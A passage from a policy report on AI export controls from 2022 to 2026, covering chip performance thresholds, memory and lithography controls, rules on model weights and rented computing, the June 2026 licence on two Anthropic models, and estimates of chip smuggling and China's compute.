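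| Code | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could ship a 3A090.b chip to China after notifying the Bureau and waiting 25 days, as long as the Bureau raised no objection. The entry does not cover chips for gaming computers and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

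Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, uses a die of the same size as the H100's. Putting the two chips' specifications into the formulas gives:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP (× 8) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Result | 3A090.a | Not covered |

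The H100's total processing performance is more than three times the main threshold. The H20's is 1.3% below 2,400, so the first row for 3A090.b doesn't cover it, and neither does the second, because its performance density is below 3.2. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the total processing performance of one H100.

The density rule explains why the H20 has a very large die that does little computing for its size. If Nvidia had put the same 2,368 points of performance on a die of 700 square millimetres, the density would have been 3.4 and the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b. On 400 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.92, putting the chip in the top category with the H100. A chip with this much performance needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay outside the control. The rule therefore makes chips that avoid it more expensive to produce, which is an obstacle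 but not a ban.

The performance density threshold also discourages buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones, but it doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would together match an H100's TPP, and none would need a licence under this entry. However, linking them would be expensive, use a lot of power and reduce speed considerably.

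A larger weakness is that TPP leaves out memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 is much better at this work than its TPP suggests. The Bureau chose its 2023 thresholds mainly with training large models in mind, but running them has since become a larger share of AI developers' chip use. The government later restricted the H20 by other means, then reversed that decision.

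Any published threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. Lowering the threshold restricts a larger number of ordinary products, and keeping it secret would leave honest exporters unsure what they can sell. The Bureau can keep revising the threshold, but new chips take years to design and customers want to know what they will be allowed to buy.

The thresholds also depend on accurate information about the chip. A Chinese company could understate a chip's capabilities when ordering it from a factory in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Bureau therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. They could overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer, or by showing that a trusted company had packaged the chip and that it contained fewer than 30 billion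 transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.) The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence. McGuire considers this an important fix because the government had not fully enforced the earlier restrictions.

### Memory and chipmaking machines

A country that can't buy the best chips can try to make its own. Preventing this requires controls earlier in the supply chain, starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an H100 or H20.

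The Bureau added HBM to the control list in December 2024. Exporters need a licence to send it to Macau or any arms-embargoed country if its memory bandwidth density, which is its speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, is above 2. A common type, HBM3, moves 819 gigabytes per second and takes up a little over 100 square millimetres, so its density is around 7. The threshold is low enough that manufacturers have little room to design a version for China that falls just under it. The control mainly affects Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

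This entry doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. So when the control began, a Chinese company couldn't buy separate HBM stacks for its own processors without a licence, but it could still buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20.

Lithography machines are harder to replace. They print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a pattern, and finer circuits generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older deep ultraviolet immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Their wavelength is too long to print the finest circuits in one pass, but a factory can come closer by printing a layer several times, which adds steps and defects. ASML also makes most of these machines, and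 the Japanese company Nikon makes some.

The United States couldn't control this equipment effectively on its own. If only American toolmakers stopped selling to an advanced Chinese factory, Tokyo Electron in Japan could take many of the orders. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products the rule blocked. The Bureau replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls putting American companies at a disadvantage.

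The Dutch government had withheld permission for ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In early 2023 American officials persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to go further. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July of that year, and the Dutch began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither government's rules named China as the target. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over some slightly older immersion machines if they contained any American parts, and a year later the Dutch took over the licensing of those models.

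The United States relied mainly on the foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that had comparable controls or were expected to adopt them. An ally could therefore keep its own licensing system by making it strict enough. South Korea and Taiwan did not get the exemption. The exemption avoided an open dispute over American jurisdiction, but it makes the controls depend on governments whose companies lose sales and which may judge the danger differently.

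The same problem arises with foreign-owned factories inside China. In 2023 the Biden administration let a few foreign chipmakers import most American tools there without individual licences. The Trump administration ended this in August 2025, saying it would grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026, and their aims

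The October 2022 rule was the first to restrict advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment together. Its stated purpose was to keep exports from advancing China's military modernisation and surveillance. The Bureau also said it wanted to avoid undercutting American technological leadership or unduly interfering with trade.

A year later the Bureau gave the same military aim, specifying that it feared frontier models could help with unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. It had also found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the 2023 rule not only changed the thresholds but also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to dozens of other countries.

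The stated goal of the December 2024 package was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Along with the memory and equipment controls, the Bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to expand the controls greatly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. It sorted countries into three groups: close allies with easy access, countries that would normally get nothing, and everyone else. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), each country in the last group would by default be limited to a total of 790 million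 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which is enough for one very large data centre.

Governments and companies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau didn't formally repeal it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied, since some parts added older guidance to the regulations. The Bureau kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and dropped most of the rest.

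Trade has played a larger part in the official reasons since then. When the Bureau opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it said they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". In July it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promises to prevent diversion. The Emirates also reaffirmed its commitment to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres. The new approach lets Washington bargain with each country instead of rationing chips by formula, as the diffusion rule would have done.

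The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. The Bureau cited the danger that China and other arms-embargoed countries could use rented computing for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, gave a broader purpose in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

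Safety came closest to being an official aim in the diffusion rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as giving access to the most advanced models and chips to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". These were mainly meant to keep chips and models away from thieves and hostile users, and would not have made an American developer test a new model for longer. The independent testing required for H200 sales to China likewise covers the chip's performance and security, not the models trained on it.

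The other rules address some of the dangers that worry safety researchers, such as AI-designed weapons and cyberattacks, but only by denying computing power to particular countries.

### Pending bills and chips that report their location

As of early December 2026, McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures on chip exports before the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, to China into law for at least 18 months, so the Bureau could not relax them overnight as it can its own rules. Another, the MATCH Act, would strengthen the equipment controls and ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China. American law would then decide whether those machines can go to China, a decision the Dutch government has so far mostly made itself.

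Other proposals concern what happens after a sale. A licence officer who approves a shipment of chips to a data centre in Malaysia may not know a year later whether they are still there. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. Sastry and colleagues had earlier suggested an international registry of AI chips, which would make location checks more useful by recording where each chip is supposed to be.

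One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. China is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. Delaying the answer would only make the chip look farther away.

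The method doesn't give an exact address, and real connections are slower than the theoretical limit, so it would need servers fairly close to the chips. A compliant data centre with a poor connection could fail the test. A smuggler might extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from a different machine in Malaysia, or disconnect the chip. A failure to respond would need to have consequences, such as an inspection or a halt to further sales, and some proposals would go as far as disabling the chip remotely.

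Nvidia has opposed building remote shutdown functions into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them, though it has developed optional software that can report where chips are. Foreign customers may not distinguish between the two. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. A tracking requirement could make smuggling riskier but also push lawful buyers towards other suppliers.

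Even a perfect location check would leave a large gap, because a chip can stay in its approved data centre in Malaysia and pass every test while a developer in Shanghai uses it full-time.

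## Controls on models, rented computing and technical knowledge

Customs officers have nothing to inspect when a developer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia. Finished models are just as hard for them to control, because a model can cross a border as a file, as a service or as training material for another model.

### Copies, access and distillation

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies at almost no cost.

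Most customers never receive the model's weights. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model, and the developer's computers return the answers. The developer can watch for misuse and cut customers off. But a foreign user needs only the model's answers to get help finding flaws in a bank's software.

Developers can also train another model to imitate those answers, a technique called distillation. They routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap version of a large one. Distilling a rival's model captures some of the benefit of an expensive training run for the price of the answers. The new model learns mainly the skills that the answers display, so it isn't a copy, and its developer still needs chips and a decent model to start from.

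In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those figures don't measure how much the three companies gained. Distillation of this kind fits badly into export law because an official would struggle to identify which of the 16 million answers was the controlled item.

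### The 2025 control on model weights

The diffusion rule of January 2025 rationed chips and also created a control code, 4E091, for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared that advanced models would help amateurs make chemical and biological weapons, strengthen cyberattacks and support mass surveillance. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), BIS expected evasion through foreign subsidiaries to be even worse with weights than with chips, because anyone with a copy of the weights can instantly send them anywhere in the world.

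The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took at least 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed would need a little over three months for that. The Bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability, and it was a shaky one from the start. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens it learns from. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

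6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A week after the Bureau issued the rule, DeepSeek published R1, which was built on V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

Above the threshold, sending weights to any country needed a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 allies did not need one if they stored the weights outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, in a facility that met strict security standards. Officials would normally refuse licences to everyone else. Under one of the security standards, if a connection could send out the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a reviewed API. For the one-terabyte model, this would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second.

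The Bureau also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that the Bureau could enforce this, or that every foreign developer would hear about it.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) exempted published weights and closed models no more capable than the best published one. It measured capability by compute, so a closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If any developer, even a Chinese one, had published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations would no longer have needed a US licence.

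Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Bureau began withdrawing it two days before the deadline of 15 May 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) reports. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* lists three official reasons: the burden on industry, the harm to innovation and resentment among countries placed in the second tier. None of them is specifically about model weights. The November 2026 chip rule formally deleted code 4E091, and Morrison Foerster mentions no replacement.

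### Chips for rent

A customer who rents a chip abroad uses it remotely without receiving the chip itself, and usually without receiving any controlled software or technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Bureau opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export.

The diffusion rule addressed this problem indirectly. It included a warning that a cloud company might be guilty of aiding a violation if it helped certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold, because the customer would probably export the weights. That warning depended on the control on weights, so withdrawing the rule appeared to reopen the gap, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* points out.

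Some members of Congress thought the Bureau needed a new law. In December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that the Bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote training on American chips. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let officials extend existing controls to remote use that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

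The Bureau acted in November without waiting for it. By then, Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The Bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

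Legally, the rule still applies to the hardware. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or owned from there. That equals about 758 H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. The limit therefore blocks frontier training but still lets Chinese customers train smaller models and run finished ones.

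Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one, and a later change of customers can also trigger the licence requirement. Companies that were already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over how to add up the computing power and over the Bureau's account of which earlier arrangements were legal.

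### A licence to use a model

The 2025 rule restricted who could have a model's weights but left foreigners free to use the model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted use as well.

From April, Anthropic limited access to its most powerful model, Mythos 5, to the US government and a few dozen technology and security companies. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the model had found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards. A US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way past those safeguards.

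On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, at first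 only to partners the government had approved. The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

Mayer Brown considers the letter new because it treated a model itself as controlled technology and access over the internet as an export. The letter also relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

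Unlike the chip rules, the June letter took an American product off the market at home, which showed that export law can also restrain an American AI developer. Export law could also support voluntary agreements. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the scheme. But Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and still faced controls, so other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

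### China's draft of October 2026

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports 14 bans and 26 restrictions among the 40. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft also lists design techniques for AI chips built in stacked layers.

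AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the list includes technology for computing clusters, and that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology. They would not apply to access through websites, apps or APIs. If Alibaba had such a model, it could serve a Brazilian customer from computers in China without a licence, but would need one to install the model in São Paulo.

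Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The simplified licensing suggests that a new open release could still need permission. The list is only a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the list came out.

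China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But even a routine entry can give Beijing leverage. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

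| | Sending weights abroad | Foreign use over the internet | Published weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence above the threshold | Free | Free | Withdrawn before the deadline |
| US letter, June 2026 | Licence for two models | Licence for the same two | Not covered | Lifted after 18 days |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Licence or ban if the model contains listed technology | Free | Free if already public | Not final, but some transfers need registration |

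### Companies' own bans

Developers can refuse foreign customers without waiting for a government to require it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic already excluded customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region it doesn't serve. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lost access even though Anthropic served Singapore. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments, and could use its models for military work or distillation.

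A company can introduce a ban like this overnight, without having to decide whether a chatbot's answer is an export, but it can drop the ban just as quickly. Anthropic has estimated that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, and the customers it turned away could buy from another developer. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because the cautious firm alone loses revenue unless its competitors adopt the same rule.

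### Do open-weight models make these controls pointless?

Requiring licences for a model mostly inconveniences honest customers if an open-weight model can do the same things. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and an American licence rule can't stop them from publishing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues more broadly that restrictions on models or chips will not fully prevent their spread.

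That is a good reason not to expect permanent secrecy, but the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months, and a temporary delay can be useful. Suppose an open model will match a closed one in g months, and the people at risk need h months to prepare for what it can do. With no control, they are exposed for h months. A control that works perfectly cuts this to h − g months, or to zero if g is at least h. If the gap is six months, a software company that needs three months to repair its products will finish before an open model catches up, but a country that needs two years to prepare for a new biological threat will still be exposed for 18 months.

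The case for delay is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw in days. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos for this reason, giving software companies a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. But a repair helps only when customers install it, and many organisations are slow to do so.

The delay is also worth much less if defenders lose the tool too, because h, as defined above, then doesn't shrink during the delay. When Anthropic shut down Mythos worldwide in June, the companies using it to find flaws had to stop, and the first of them got it back two weeks later. Chatham House objects that cutting off allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens preparation for a global crisis.

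Limits on foreign use do less to slow the race. Chatham House notes that a clampdown just before release doesn't change the pace of frontier development, because the developer has already built the model. A foreign rival can also keep training its own models. The limits slow that rival mainly by making distillation harder, and the November rule on rented chips may slow it by making large training runs harder to arrange. Both measures could widen g, as could Beijing if it used its new licensing powers to hold back Chinese open-weight releases. But a wider gap would only delay when others can download a model with a given ability.

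## What the chip controls have achieved

America's chip controls have leaked badly since 2022, but China still has far less computing power than the United States. The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to see, and there is little sign that American developers have used their computing advantage to be more careful.

### How many restricted chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine known cases with guesses about the unknown ones. They usually give the result in H100-equivalents, converting each chip by dividing its top 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as about 0.15.

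The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group used indictments and press investigations to list alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the count for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and scaled up the rest to allow for undetected smuggling.

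The estimated total depends heavily on how much of the smuggling investigators found. If all 282,000 were genuine and investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, the true total would be about 350,000. If they had found 10%, it would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's second method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers have to be visible enough to find customers. It multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute.

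Two earlier estimates are lower. One, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), covers only 2024. The other, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends that work to 2025.

| | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
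| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. They also depend heavily on a few large cases. Two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the compute on Epoch AI's list of allegations. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

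In a separate check using trade statistics, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher estimate, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. That would power roughly a million H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking.

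Nanos and colleagues base part of their argument on the price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. They estimate at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If all of it were eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it would amount to 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. But the customs category also includes legal servers, and much of the firm's data is private, so outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

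The cases researchers can document from public records are tiny by comparison. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months, along with 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. These chips would not train a frontier model, but most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry, and a small military system may need only a few dozen chips.

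### The prosecutions, Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) points out that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, though the indictment specifically traces $510 million worth there.

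In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Epoch AI lists the case as involving about 10,000 H100s. Most of the allegations on its list have not yet led to convictions.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is harder to judge. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and rented many of them to Chinese customers, which was generally legal. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were there. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

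If Nvidia's recount is right, Epoch AI's list of allegations shrinks by 39%. Epoch AI's published estimate already allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Jensen Huang faced more than 11 hours of questions in the House on 1 December 2026 and testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, and he replied, according to Mollman, "It was not a lie". He said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because it seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside some boxes.

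Huang's main defence was that Nvidia can't easily see where its chips go, because it sells them to computer makers, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies. The hearing also covered his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He told the committee he doesn't believe she is an intelligence asset and that he gave her no sensitive information. Beijing calls the allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

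Even if Nvidia knew nothing about smuggling, it had reasons to be suspicious of Megaspeed. McGuire recounts that ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore company three weeks after the October 2023 rule cut off Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed had no customers or relevant experience and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. After Nvidia stopped selling to it, Megaspeed reportedly kept getting Nvidia chips from other suppliers.

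The testimony did not reveal how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, which is the most important number. McGuire complains that Huang could not or would not say. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia.

Officials could have done more checking themselves. In 2025 the United States had eight export control officers abroad. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress provides the money, 65 by the end of 2027.

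### China's computing power

Smuggling matters less if a country can get most of the chips it needs legally. ChinaTalk estimated in early 2026 how much compute Chinese companies could use and where it came from:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
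| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the rented chips it is 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly puts about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

Over half of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is smuggled or rented. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar result in October 2026, with 24% rented and 22% smuggled, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). If controls had stopped both smuggling and rental, China would have had about half as much compute, assuming its companies found no replacement. The rental figure is particularly rough, because cloud companies don't publish how much of their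 capacity goes to Chinese customers.

These shares don't measure how much compute China would have had without the controls, but sales of the weakened H20 give some indication. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on about 1.5 million of these chips, which together provided some 224,000 H100-equivalents. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by the Aperia allegations, the same money would have bought 720,000 H100s, more than three times the compute, if Nvidia could have supplied them. Buyers of smuggled chips also pay more because of the restrictions, as resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

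The controls have held best on memory and chipmaking machines, further up the supply chain. Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, each on average about seven times as powerful by its specifications. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. An earlier forecast by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which deliberately assumed very high Chinese production, also put Huawei at 4% in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

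High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use memory that it stockpiled from abroad or smuggled in. If Huawei relies on Chinese memory alone once the stockpile is gone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Its chipmaking partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC. Foreign parts have hidden some of this weakness. Huawei's best 2025 chip contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown.

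Comparing processing speeds exaggerates the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more. Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models but not to train them. That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek may have chosen the chip for this work because of its memory speed per dollar.

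Chinese developers have been able to rent the better chips for training. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) describes them as the dominant customers in Southeast Asia's rental market. The Institute for Progress expected their rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later if nothing changed. The November 2026 rule was meant to stop this.

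### Have Chinese models fallen behind?

On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had found a gap twice as large in October. Both estimates can be right because they cover different skills, but the difference between them is large for an American company deciding how long it can delay a release.

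Neither number measures the effect of the chip controls. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones and leave out unreleased models. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind closed models. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, so export controls can't explain that gap.

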